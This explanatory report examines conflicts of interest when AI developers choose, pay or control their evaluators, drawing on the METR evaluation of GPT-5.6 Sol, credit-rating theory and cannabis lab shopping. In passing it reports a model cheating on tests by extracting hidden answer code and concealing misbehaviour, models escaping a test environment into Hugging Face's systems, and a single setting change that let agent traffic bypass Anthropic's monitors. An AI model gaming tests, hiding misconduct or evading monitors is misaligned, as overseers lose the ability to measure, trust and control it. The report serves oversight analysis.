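# Conflicts of interest when AI developers pay the firms that test their models

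## What it means for AI developers to pay their evaluators

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before release and often ask outside organisations to test them too. These third-party evaluators may be nonprofits, commercial firms or government institutes, and they either test a developer's models or check its safety practices. Much of their work is dangerous-capability testing, which measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as help a novice build a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The developer usually reports on the testing in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

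Outside evaluators have a role because a developer has mixed motives when it judges its own product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the same company is pursuing capability, speed and market position while it decides whether its system is too risky to release. Yet outside evaluators need the company's permission to do their work, and the company sometimes pays them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what evaluators examine, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted.

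In a developer-pays arrangement (called producer-pays in other industries), the developer chooses the evaluator and pays its fee. This creates a conflict of interest because the evaluator's job is to report what it finds, but its next contract depends on a company that would prefer some findings to others. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this, and that the company said at the same time that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

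### One evaluation from start to finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, and both organisations published accounts of the result. METR took no fee, so the case shows how much a developer controls when it doesn't pay the evaluator.

Outside firms need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, because the model sits on the developer's servers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members engage assessors at the times and depths that they expect to be most informative. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations, twelve of which were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems that anyone can download.

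Then the parties agree on scope, fee and secrecy. METR used its own suite of software tasks and concentrated on what Sol could do rather than on how well it behaved, because it regarded capability as the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in credit for using its models. Some decline it, and no payment depends on the result. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it does accept access to models and free use of them, including for its own research and engineering.

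The secrecy terms are strict. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and anything a tester creates or discovers by using an unreleased model. METR worked under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it has strict internal rules as well. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers on a given evaluation can see what the unreleased model writes, and that new staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

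OpenAI then gave METR access to the model through an API, which let METR send prompts to OpenAI's servers and get answers back without holding the model itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside testing works this way. METR could use the final version of Sol and a "railfree" variant, and could see the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide and updated answers to a METR questionnaire.

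METR (2026) wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, but the model's cheating complicated the estimate. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model succeeds half of the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

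METR published all of the figures and said that none was a robust measurement. An evaluator that wanted to please its client could have published only the figure that suited the client, without lying. METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own risk framework. It based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

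OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before METR could post it. METR said that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften any wording. But METR also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

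OpenAI summarized METR's work in one paragraph of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which appeared thirteen days after METR's report. The summary included the unusually high cheating rate and METR's doubts about the measurement. It omitted the three estimates, METR's remark that the model had concealed misbehaviour, and the caveat about OpenAI's right to block conclusions. OpenAI also added its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model more persistent. OpenAI linked to the full report, so readers can compare the two. Readers cannot always make such a comparison. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, or use them without naming them.

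### Testing a model and auditing a company

METR's work on Sol was a model test. Finding out whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules takes a different kind of examination. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises AI systems or the organisations that run them, and verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. In an audit, which may draw on both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows rules, either its own or the law's.

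Auditing a developer's compliance is different from assessing its model's risk, because a developer can follow every rule it wrote and still release a dangerous model, or skip checks it promised and release a harmless one. Illinois's law on frontier AI, SB 315, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and, separately, to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance. The Frontier Model Forum excludes regulatory compliance assessments and broader auditing from its account of third-party assessment.

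Some work falls in between. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, so METR could judge the company's reasoning and evidence as well as the model. The same month, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw that METR found. The systems monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors entirely. Testing the model through an API would have had little chance of revealing this flaw.

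Work of this sort lets the evaluator see more but also ties it more closely to the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A ban on equity removes one financial interest, but the evaluator still needs the developer to keep granting access, and Charnock and colleagues warn that long-term proximity can itself weaken independence.

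### What capture is

Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator's dependence on a developer shifts its findings or choice of tests toward what the developer wants. An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, which puts them under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize that access. An evaluator that refuses fees is therefore still exposed to capture, though less than one that relies on them.

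Capture differs from fraud, in which someone knowingly reports something false. A captured evaluator may believe every word it writes, so rules against lying will not catch its bias. Kalkar and colleagues, who draw on research into forensic experts, argue that bias can influence what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, without conscious intent.

Incompetence is also different from a conflict of interest, since a careless tester may make mistakes regardless of what the client wants. OpenAI described a case in which Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, meant to run hacking exercises in an environment cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration let the models get online. The lapse was serious, but it doesn't suggest that Irregular wanted to flatter OpenAI.

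In principle, one can tell capture from honest error because captured results consistently favour the client. This is hard to apply to dangerous-capability tests. The worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as Brundage and colleagues note, so a tester short of time or skill will tend to report too little danger, which is usually the result the developer wants. Readers therefore cannot tell from one reassuring report whether the model is safe, the tester was weak or the tester was captured. A developer can also get favourable results without corrupting anyone, by choosing weak testers.

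A developer that pays for its own testing may choose a lenient tester, or order several tests and use the most favourable, a practice known as lab shopping. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when developers can shop around, evaluators have an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers may also be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect it to go well.

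An evaluation's scope may also be too narrow to reveal problems. In the summer of 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. But narrow scope by itself is weak evidence that a developer has captured its evaluator, because evaluators have good reasons to specialise. METR, for example, explained and defended its decision to focus on Sol's capabilities.

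Once the results are in, an evaluator may soften its conclusions by describing the same data in milder terms. The results may also go unpublished, either because the contract lets the developer refuse publication or because the evaluator decides that a dispute isn't worth the risk of losing future work. Withholding results can mislead readers even when every evaluator is honest and everything published is true. For example, a developer could commission five sound reports and release only the most favorable one.

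### Cannabis, and three questions to ask

Cannabis testing has the same structure, but its results are much easier to check. Labels on legal cannabis products state how much THC, the main intoxicant, they contain. Many buyers read a high percentage as a sign of quality and will pay more for it, so growers want a high number. US states that have legalised cannabis generally require a licensed laboratory to test it before sale, but the grower usually chooses and pays the laboratory, and can try another if the results are disappointing. An AI developer usually wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test, but the tester has the same reason to oblige. The comparison is useful because THC is a physical quantity, so another laboratory can measure the same product again, and researchers can check thousands of results for bias in the growers' favour.

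In either field, it helps to ask who chooses the tester, who pays, and who supplies the sample, since these may be different parties. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can require a firm to undergo a review by an outside "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm pays in both cases, as Kalkar and colleagues note. When the regulator makes the appointment, the firm cannot pick a lenient reviewer.

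Even an honest tester can report only on the sample it receives. A cannabis lab tests a portion of the crop, and an AI evaluator tests whatever version of the model answers its prompts. The problems that Brundage and colleagues list for testers include developers updating a model during an evaluation, or switching to a weaker or compressed version without saying so when their servers are overloaded. Testers have limited means of detecting such a switch. METR took no fee for the Sol evaluation, but it needed OpenAI's agreement and could test only the versions that OpenAI supplied. Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator, pays it and controls the models it will test.

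## How payment and choice of tester can distort results

Simple arithmetic shows how far lab shopping can distort results, and when a tester gains by pleasing its client.

### Choosing among honest results

Suppose, for illustration, that a batch of cannabis contains 19% THC and that the grower wants a label of at least 20%. The laboratories are honest, but their measurements scatter around the true value in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. One test reaches 20% about 31% of the time. If the grower orders several independent tests and uses the highest, it fails only when every test falls short:

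chance of passing = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the chance that a single test passes and n is the number of tests. Three tests raise the chance of at least one pass from 31% to about 67%. The highest of the grower's three results averages about 20.7% THC. That is 0.85 standard deviations, or 1.7 percentage points, above the true value, even though no laboratory is biased.

If the grower stops at the first pass, it will pay for about 2.2 tests on average instead of three and still succeed 67% of the time. The labels on batches that pass will average about 21.3%, because a 19% batch can pass only when the test result is too high.

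*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI developers that submit several versions of a model to a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. It approximates the expected best score as μ + σ√(2 ln N), where μ is the true score, σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of attempts. The approximation suits large N but is too high for small N. For three cannabis tests, it would give 22.0% instead of 20.7%.

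In a dangerous-capability test, the developer wants a low result rather than a high one. Suppose a model is dangerous and each evaluator, working independently, has a 70% chance of detecting the danger. A single evaluator misses it 30% of the time. If the developer commissions three evaluations and publishes only the most favorable, readers learn of the danger only when all three evaluators find it, so they are falsely reassured about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If the developer published all three reports, readers would be falsely reassured only when every evaluator missed the danger, which would happen 2.7% of the time.

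| Number of independent tests | Chance that the best THC result reaches 20% | Average best THC result | Chance that the cleanest report misses a real danger | Chance that all the reports miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 19.0% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 52% | 20.1% | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 67% | 20.7% | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 84% | 21.3% | 83% | 0.2% |

More testing can therefore leave the public better or worse informed, depending on who decides what to publish.

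These figures assume that testers make independent errors, which is often untrue. Laboratories that receive the same unrepresentative sample will tend to err in the same direction. If the errors in the cannabis example had a correlation of 0.5, the average best result of three would fall from 20.7% to 20.2%. Likewise, evaluators that use similar methods will tend to overlook the same dangers. This reduces how much a developer can gain by choosing among their reports, and also how much the public can learn from seeing all of them.

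Shopping also works better when tests are noisier. With a standard deviation of half a point instead of 2 points, one test of the 19% batch would reach 20% only about 2% of the time, and the best of three about 7%. AI evaluation leaves much more room for disagreement. For example, METR's estimates for Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating, and evaluators could honestly have chosen different rules.

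### When it pays a tester to inflate

A tester can also give the client the result it wants on the first attempt. Let R be the profit that the tester keeps by inflating, usually the profit from a client that would otherwise leave. Let p be the chance that someone catches the tester, F the fine, and L the future profit that it loses when its reputation suffers. Inflating pays when

R > p × (F + L)

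A laboratory makes more money by reporting honestly when the chance of detection is higher than R ÷ (F + L). Suppose a grower brings a laboratory $60,000 in profit a year (R) and will leave if the laboratory reports honest figures. If caught inflating its figures, the laboratory pays a $100,000 fine (F) and loses $500,000 in profit from other clients (L). The break-even detection rate is then $60,000 ÷ $600,000, or 10%. If buyers and other clients didn't care about the scandal, only the fine would deter the laboratory, and the rate would have to exceed 60%.

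Competition raises R. A laboratory with no rivals keeps a grower's business even if it is honest, so it gains nothing by inflating results. Once a rival offers higher numbers, an honest laboratory loses the whole account. The client's freedom to go elsewhere therefore matters more than the fee itself. The number of clients matters too. If ten growers of the same size all wanted inflated results, and the laboratory still risked only one fine and one loss of reputation, it would break even on inflating even if it were certain to get caught.

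Ordinary measurement error makes inflation harder to detect. With the same standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two honest tests of one batch has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a regulator that retests one sample could easily mistake a 2-point inflation for chance. The regulator would have to retest about eight samples for an average gap of 2 points to be twice its standard error. An AI model may never be tested a second time, and an evaluator's failure to report a danger may be discovered only if someone misuses the model.

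Concern for reputation doesn't always make testers honest, either. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) models credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by their risk of default and are usually paid by the companies that issue them. An agency wants investors to think it credible and issuers to think it lenient. Frenkel shows that in markets with few issuers, agencies may inflate ratings to build both reputations at once. This is relevant to frontier AI because only a few companies buy evaluations of the most capable models, and each is likely to remember how an evaluator treated it.

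### What the theory of ratings shopping predicts

Economists developed the theory of ratings shopping largely to explain the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when many complex securities with top ratings collapsed. Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why ratings had become inflated only recently. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) proposed that ratings became inflated because assets had become more complex. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, but issuers can choose which forecasts to publish. Agencies give similar forecasts for simple assets, so issuers gain little by shopping, but the forecasts differ more as assets become more complex, and the most favorable one then overstates the asset's value by more.

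*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also allows the agencies to lie. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability d. The agency sets a fee and then privately gets a signal about the investment, which is correct with probability e. It proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish. Investors buy two units if they believe the investment is good, but only one if they believe it is bad or don't know. "Sophisticated" investors understand everyone's incentives, while "trusting" ones take ratings at face value.

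An issuer will never pay to publish a bad rating, so an agency that gets a bad signal can earn its fee only by lying. If the investment then defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it future profits of L. Following a bad signal, the investment really is bad with probability e and then defaults with probability d. The agency therefore inflates whenever

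fee > e × d × L

The rating agency lies under the same condition as the tester, except that a default exposes the lie and there is no fine. If the agency's signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time and its future profits are worth $10 million, it will lie for any fee above $1.8 million. In a boom that cuts the default rate to 5%, it will lie for any fee above $450,000. Booms also bring in more trusting investors, and because they are willing to overpay, the agency can charge more. Bolton and colleagues therefore predict that ratings will be most inflated in good times and for issuers that bring an agency large or repeated business.

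In this model, sophisticated investors recognize when an agency always gives good ratings, so they learn nothing from its rating and refuse to pay the inflated price. Trusting investors buy two units whatever the quality. The economic result is worse than if the agency didn't exist, because without ratings everyone would have bought one unit.

Bolton and colleagues also find that competition can make matters worse even when every agency is honest. If each agency's signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating when there is one agency and a 36% chance of at least one good rating when there are two. The issuer can then publish the good rating and suppress a bad one. This depends on there being enough trusting investors, because the issuer can't fool sophisticated ones.

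Competition can help in the model. Two truthful agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings, and a monopolist can be more tempted to inflate because it can charge more. But a monopolist also has more future business to lose. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods, so that reputation depended on later profits, one agency told the truth under exactly the same conditions as two. The only remaining effect of competition was the harm from issuers shopping for ratings. If issuers had to buy ratings from both agencies regardless of the outcome, however, investors would get the full benefit of the second opinion.

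The model probably overstates the power of reputation because it assumes that, after a default, investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied, an assumption Bolton and colleagues concede is "somewhat extreme". An AI evaluator that missed a danger could usually blame the limits of its methods, often correctly.

Bolton and colleagues also consider an issuer that responds to a bad rating by splitting the investment into safer and riskier parts. It keeps the riskier part and makes the other just safe enough to get a good rating. An AI developer could do something similar by fixing only the failures that an evaluator found and then asking for another test. The fixes might be real improvements, but the second result would be weaker evidence about dangers that the test didn't cover.

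### Whether careful readers can correct for shopping

If everyone knew that shopping occurred, readers might discount favourable reports. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) examines this possibility with fully rational investors. When investors know that an agency has produced a rating, the issuer has to disclose it, since they would take silence as bad news. But when they cannot tell how many ratings the issuer obtained, the issuer can hide an unfavourable one by acting as if it had never asked for it. Investors allow for this in the price they pay, so issuers don't fool them on average, but the ratings still carry less information and investors make worse decisions.

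In the dangerous-capability example, suppose readers begin with a 20% belief that a model is dangerous, and that evaluators catch 70% of real dangers and never raise false alarms. One clean report from the only evaluator should lower that belief to about 7%. If the report is the cleanest of three, the belief should fall only to 14%. Three clean reports out of three should bring it below 1%. A reader who sees one clean report and doesn't know how many evaluations took place cannot tell whether 7% or 14% is right. This also hurts honest developers, because readers will distrust a developer that ordered one test and published it as much as one that withheld two bad reports.

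Bond investors do seem to make some allowance for inflated ratings. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found that they demanded higher yields on bonds with upward-biased ratings, and that ratings shopping was strongest among complex bonds, as the theory predicts. Bond buyers can protect themselves by paying less, but people whom a dangerous AI model might harm don't set its price, so their scepticism gives them no comparable protection.

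Paying rating agencies upfront solves only part of the problem. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency paid before it rates anything has no reason to lie, but the issuer can still suppress bad ratings. Agencies must therefore also publish every rating that an issuer pays for. Even then, an agency that has already been paid may do careless work, so Bolton and colleagues add oversight of methods. OpenAI's policy that no payment depends on the result resembles the upfront fee, but OpenAI can still decide whom to hire next time and withhold approval for publication.

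### Influence over the test itself

A client can also improve its results by influencing what the tester measures. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models this for benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. In this model, each skill's weight in the benchmark is its original weight plus an amount that depends on the firm's lobbying effort, its advantage in that skill and how open the benchmark is to influence. The incentive to lobby grows with that openness and with the value of a high score. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer would benefit from more weight on harmful tasks that its model does badly.

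Dave and colleagues tested a related arrangement in a simulated AI market. They made the evaluator a company that charged for leaderboard submissions and gave paying developers early information about how it would score new tests. They also removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which made an effect as likely as possible. In two runs, with language models making the firms' decisions, the gap between published scores and user satisfaction widened by about 0.01 on average. Best-of-several selection would be expected to widen the gap, but two runs are too few to establish the size of the effect.

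### Bias without intent

Most auditors who favour their clients do so without the calculation that the inflation condition describes, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They use the term "moral seduction" for a process in which pressure to slant conclusions builds up gradually and most professionals don't notice that they have yielded to it. They base this argument on psychological research showing that people with a stake in a conclusion concentrate on evidence that supports it and look harder for flaws in evidence against it. Studies of auditors have found the same habit. An AI evaluator with this bias might accept a model's failure at a dangerous task without further checks, but check a success for mistakes in the test.

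An auditor's role makes this bias more likely to affect the result, because auditors approve or reject accounts that the client has prepared, and people are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. An outside evaluator that reviews a developer's own risk report is in a similar position. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage this way, though without a fee.

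Small concessions can grow into larger ones. Moore and colleagues describe an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor stays quiet because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the previous errors, and by the fourth the auditor and client are actively covering up the violations. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

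Moore and colleagues doubt the common argument that the risk of scandal is enough to keep audit firms honest, because the penalties are distant and uncertain while the client's displeasure is immediate. People will often risk a larger loss later to avoid a sure loss now. The firm's interests may also differ from those of its staff. A large firm can survive losing one client, but the loss may harm the career of the partner in charge of that account. Andersen's leadership overruled recommendations on Enron from the internal group responsible for holding the firm's auditors to professional standards.

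Experiments suggest that people with this bias believe what they say. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If the participants had only been trying to please someone, their private judgements should have stayed accurate. Fines work poorly against this sort of error, because a tester who believes a biased result is accurate has no reason to worry about getting caught.

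The evidence on working auditors is less settled. The 2006 paper acknowledges that there was only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire its auditor reduces audit quality, and that researchers disagreed about whether consulting fees bias auditors. A critic, Nelson, wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had used such arguments to protect itself. Their reply is a judgement about which mistake would do more harm, and it doesn't supply the data Nelson wanted. Kalkar and colleagues call for research on bias among AI evaluators in particular.

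Disclosing the conflict may not help. Church and Kuang (2009) note in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* that earlier research found disclosure can make bias worse, because advisers who have admitted a conflict feel freer to act on it.

Even a slight bias in the client's favour matters when the client can also choose among results. In the cannabis example, suppose that each laboratory unconsciously resolves doubtful readings in the grower's favour, raising its results by an average of 1 percentage point. A single test of the 19% batch would then pass half the time, up from 31%, and the best of three would pass about 88% of the time, up from 67%. If the same tendency lowered each AI evaluator's chance of detecting a danger from 70% to 60%, the cleanest of three reports would omit the danger about 78% of the time.

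## Lab shopping and inflated potency in cannabis testing

In Oregon, a pound of cannabis flower, the dried buds that people smoke, sells for an average of $2,060 at 25% THC, about $500 more than at 20%. *Weed Regulation is Foundering. For Answers, Look to the Labs* (2025), Undark's investigation of the industry, reports these state figures. The higher price rewards lab shopping. Many states collect the laboratories' results, so researchers can look for signs of the practice in hundreds of thousands of tests.

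### Differences between laboratories in Washington

Jikomes and Zoorob (2018), in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically*, compared the state's six largest laboratories using test records from June 2014 to May 2017. For ordinary high-THC flower, the median result was 17.6% at the lowest-reading laboratory and 23.1% at the highest. A randomly chosen result from the highest-reading laboratory would exceed one from the lowest 82% of the time.

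Those gaps might only mean that growers of stronger cannabis used different laboratories. Jikomes and Zoorob therefore ran a regression on 115,626 flower tests that adjusted for the date and, in effect, compared what different laboratories reported for the same strain from the same grower. The gaps persisted after the adjustment, with Peak Analytics averaging about 23%, significantly more than any other laboratory. Results from the lower-reading laboratories were closer to independent measurements, one of which put the average for flower in Seattle at about 19%.

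These numbers reflect the *Author Correction* that Jikomes and Zoorob published in 2020. Jim MacRae, a cannabis industry analyst, had noticed duplicate records in their data. Removing them cut the total from 304,123 results to 215,285 but did not change the conclusions.

The study doesn't show that anyone cheated. Growers supply the strain names, so two samples with the same name may come from different plants, and a grower could have sent its best batches to one laboratory. Laboratories that reported higher THC in flower than others did also tended to report higher THC in concentrates and higher CBD, another compound in cannabis, as one would expect if their procedures generally produced high readings. Jikomes and Zoorob thought differences in method were the likely cause, though they also called their results consistent with reports of inflation. Jikomes worked for Leafly, a cannabis company,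 but the data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

A five-point gap between laboratories would reward lab shopping even if none of them inflated results deliberately. Yet Confidence Analytics, with the lowest potency readings of the six, had the most flower samples, which means that many growers used a laboratory that gave them low numbers.

### Bunching at 20% THC

In *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, Zoorob (2021) looked for a pattern that differences in equipment would not easily produce. Shops in Nevada and Washington preferred flower with at least 20% THC, and according to press reports, many Washington stores would not consider anything lower. There is no biological threshold at 20%, so if labs reported honestly, about as many batches should fall just below that figure as just above it.

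The McCrary test checks for a jump in the number of results at a threshold, in this case 20%. It sorts the results into narrow bins to make a histogram, fits a separate curve to the bins on each side of the threshold, and compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold. The histogram may slope up or down through 20%, but a sudden jump suggests that something has moved results across the threshold. Researchers have used the same test to look for manipulation in procurement contracts and in the investment returns of nonprofits.

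| Results examined | Number of tests | Jump at 20% THC |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, all laboratories | 55,523 | 43% |
| Washington, all laboratories | 142,847 | 17% |
| Washington, two suspended laboratories | 35,170 | 47% |
| Washington, largest laboratory | 39,981 | 1% |
| Two suspended laboratories, shared growers only | 29,336 | 52% |
| Largest laboratory, shared growers only | 21,964 | 2% |

Chance could easily produce the jumps of 1% and 2%, but not the others. Zoorob gives the statewide jumps as differences in logarithms, so Nevada's 43% means the curve was about 1.5 times as high just above 20% as just below it.

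The last two rows of the table best show whether growers or laboratories caused the jump at 20%. If growers were fine-tuning their plants or doctoring their samples to get past 20%, the jump should appear at every laboratory they used. Zoorob therefore looked only at growers that had used both the largest laboratory and the suspended ones. Their results jumped at 20% at the suspended laboratories but not at the largest, which suggests that the laboratories were responsible.

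The evidence is still circumstantial, as Zoorob acknowledges, because a histogram cannot show how the results came about. Growers may have sent different batches to each laboratory, or spiked only the samples sent to laboratories they expected not to notice. A laboratory could also have let growers discard a result of 19.8% and try again. If the discarded results never reached the state's records, this would produce a jump at 20% even if every measurement were accurate. Zoorob picked the two laboratories because Washington had already suspended them for testing irregularities. Their results support using the McCrary test to find suspect laboratories, but they cannot show how common such laboratories are.

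The McCrary test also misses a laboratory that inflates every result by the same amount. Adding three percentage points to every result would shift the histogram to the right and leave it smooth at 20%.

### Anomalies in other states

Yasha Kahn found two patterns in nearly 400,000 THC results for cannabis flower from 70 laboratories in Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan and Oregon. Kahn presented the analysis to state regulators in October 2023, and the trade publication MJBizDaily described it in *Marijuana lab-testing analysis finds routine THC inflation, data manipulation* (2023). Some laboratories' results had a normal-looking spread but averaged about 25% higher than other laboratories' results for the same flower. Other laboratories' results had several peaks, often at round numbers such as 25% or 35% THC, which suggests that these laboratories adjusted results for particular clients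 or samples. Kahn estimated that selective inflation could reach 50%, so that flower with 14% THC would be labelled as having 21%.

Kahn co-founded MCR Labs, a Massachusetts testing company that competes with some of the laboratories in the data and says it has lost business by refusing to inflate potency results. The data were anonymous, and other laboratory owners who reviewed the methods called the methods sound, but those owners had lost clients too. Kahn's interest is a good reason for someone independent to repeat the analysis, but it doesn't explain why results would cluster at round numbers.

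A larger dataset of Kahn's covers 2.4 million flower samples from 144 laboratories in 20 states. One of those states, Mississippi, bans flower with more than 30% THC, so growers there want a low result. Results from one Mississippi laboratory formed an ordinary bell curve, while those from another dropped off abruptly at 30%, according to Cannabis Science and Technology's *Result Manipulation* (2025). The growers' incentive to get a low result makes the Mississippi limit closer to a dangerous-capability test than the potency labels are.

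### Retests of products bought in shops

Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Uncomfortably high*, bought 23 samples of cannabis flower from ten Colorado dispensaries and had one licensed laboratory measure their THC. Colorado labels often give a range, so the researchers compared each measurement with both ends of it. The samples averaged 15.0% THC, while their labels averaged 20.3% at the low end and 24.1% at the high end. In relative terms, the measured value averaged 23.1% below the low end and 35.6% below the high end. One sample labelled 28% to 31% THC contained 15.7%.

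The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience, and it included flower collected for other projects. The researchers also relied on a single laboratory, Mile High Labs, where at least one of them worked. When the lab repeated its measurements on eight samples, the results did not differ significantly. This shows that its measurements were consistent, but it doesn't rule out that they were consistently too low.

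Other Colorado studies also measured lower potency than labels stated. *Consumer perceptions of strain differences in Cannabis aroma*, a study of smell that measured THC only incidentally, found at least 6 of 12 samples below the labeled range. *Commercial cannabis product testing* analyzed 74 samples of flower, concentrates and edibles donated by Denver-area cannabis users and found that labels were higher overall than the measured content. Neither study sampled the market at random, and none of these retests can show whether the original laboratory, the grower or something later caused the gap.

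### Uneven samples, ageing and differing methods

THC concentration differs between flowers from the top, middle and lower branches of a plant, so a retest of one or two grams may not match the batch. But this variation alone should make labels too low about as often as too high. It would produce a consistent bias only if growers picked their strongest buds for the laboratory, or altered the samples.

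THC breaks down in storage, so ageing lowers a sample's potency. An older study that Schwabe and colleagues cite found an average loss of about 17% after a year at room temperature. But THC turns into cannabinol as it breaks down, and Schwabe and colleagues found little cannabinol in their samples, so ageing is a poor explanation for their results. It is harder to rule out for the donated samples because, according to an earlier version of the Schwabe study, the researchers knew little about how long people had kept them. Ageing also cannot explain why laboratories disagree about fresh flower, or why results bunch at 20%.

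Differences in method explain more of the variation in results. Laboratories prepare samples differently and use different instruments and reference standards, and growers dry their crops to different degrees, which changes THC as a share of weight. Mike Graves, formerly a large Oklahoma grower, told Undark he had sent identical samples to six laboratories. Their results for one concentrated oil ranged from 55.6% to 73.4% THC. One joint failed for pesticides at one laboratory, failed for microbes at another and passed at three more. Graves was fighting the state over a suspended licence and had reason to blame the laboratories, but disagreement on this scale would give growers ample opportunity to shop for favourable results.

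Differences in testing method can therefore account for much of what Jikomes and Zoorob found. They are a weaker explanation for the jumps at 20% and the peaks at round numbers, since an instrument that reads high would not be expected to do so only near commercially important figures. California required all its laboratories to use a standard THC method from January 2024, and the THC levels of retail products then fell noticeably, according to Cannabis Science and Technology. The drop is consistent with both differences in method and deliberate inflation, because a standard method removes honest differences between laboratories and leaves less room to inflate results.

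### Whether high readings win business

If growers shop for high numbers, laboratories that report them should gain customers. Jeff Rawson, president of the Institute of Cannabis Science, found that among Washington laboratories with irregular practices, those reporting above-average THC gained market share each month. The state eventually shut some of them down. Cannabis Science and Technology describes the finding from a 2023 talk by Rawson but doesn't give the size of the effect. Rawson has published with Kahn, so their work is not fully independent of each other's.

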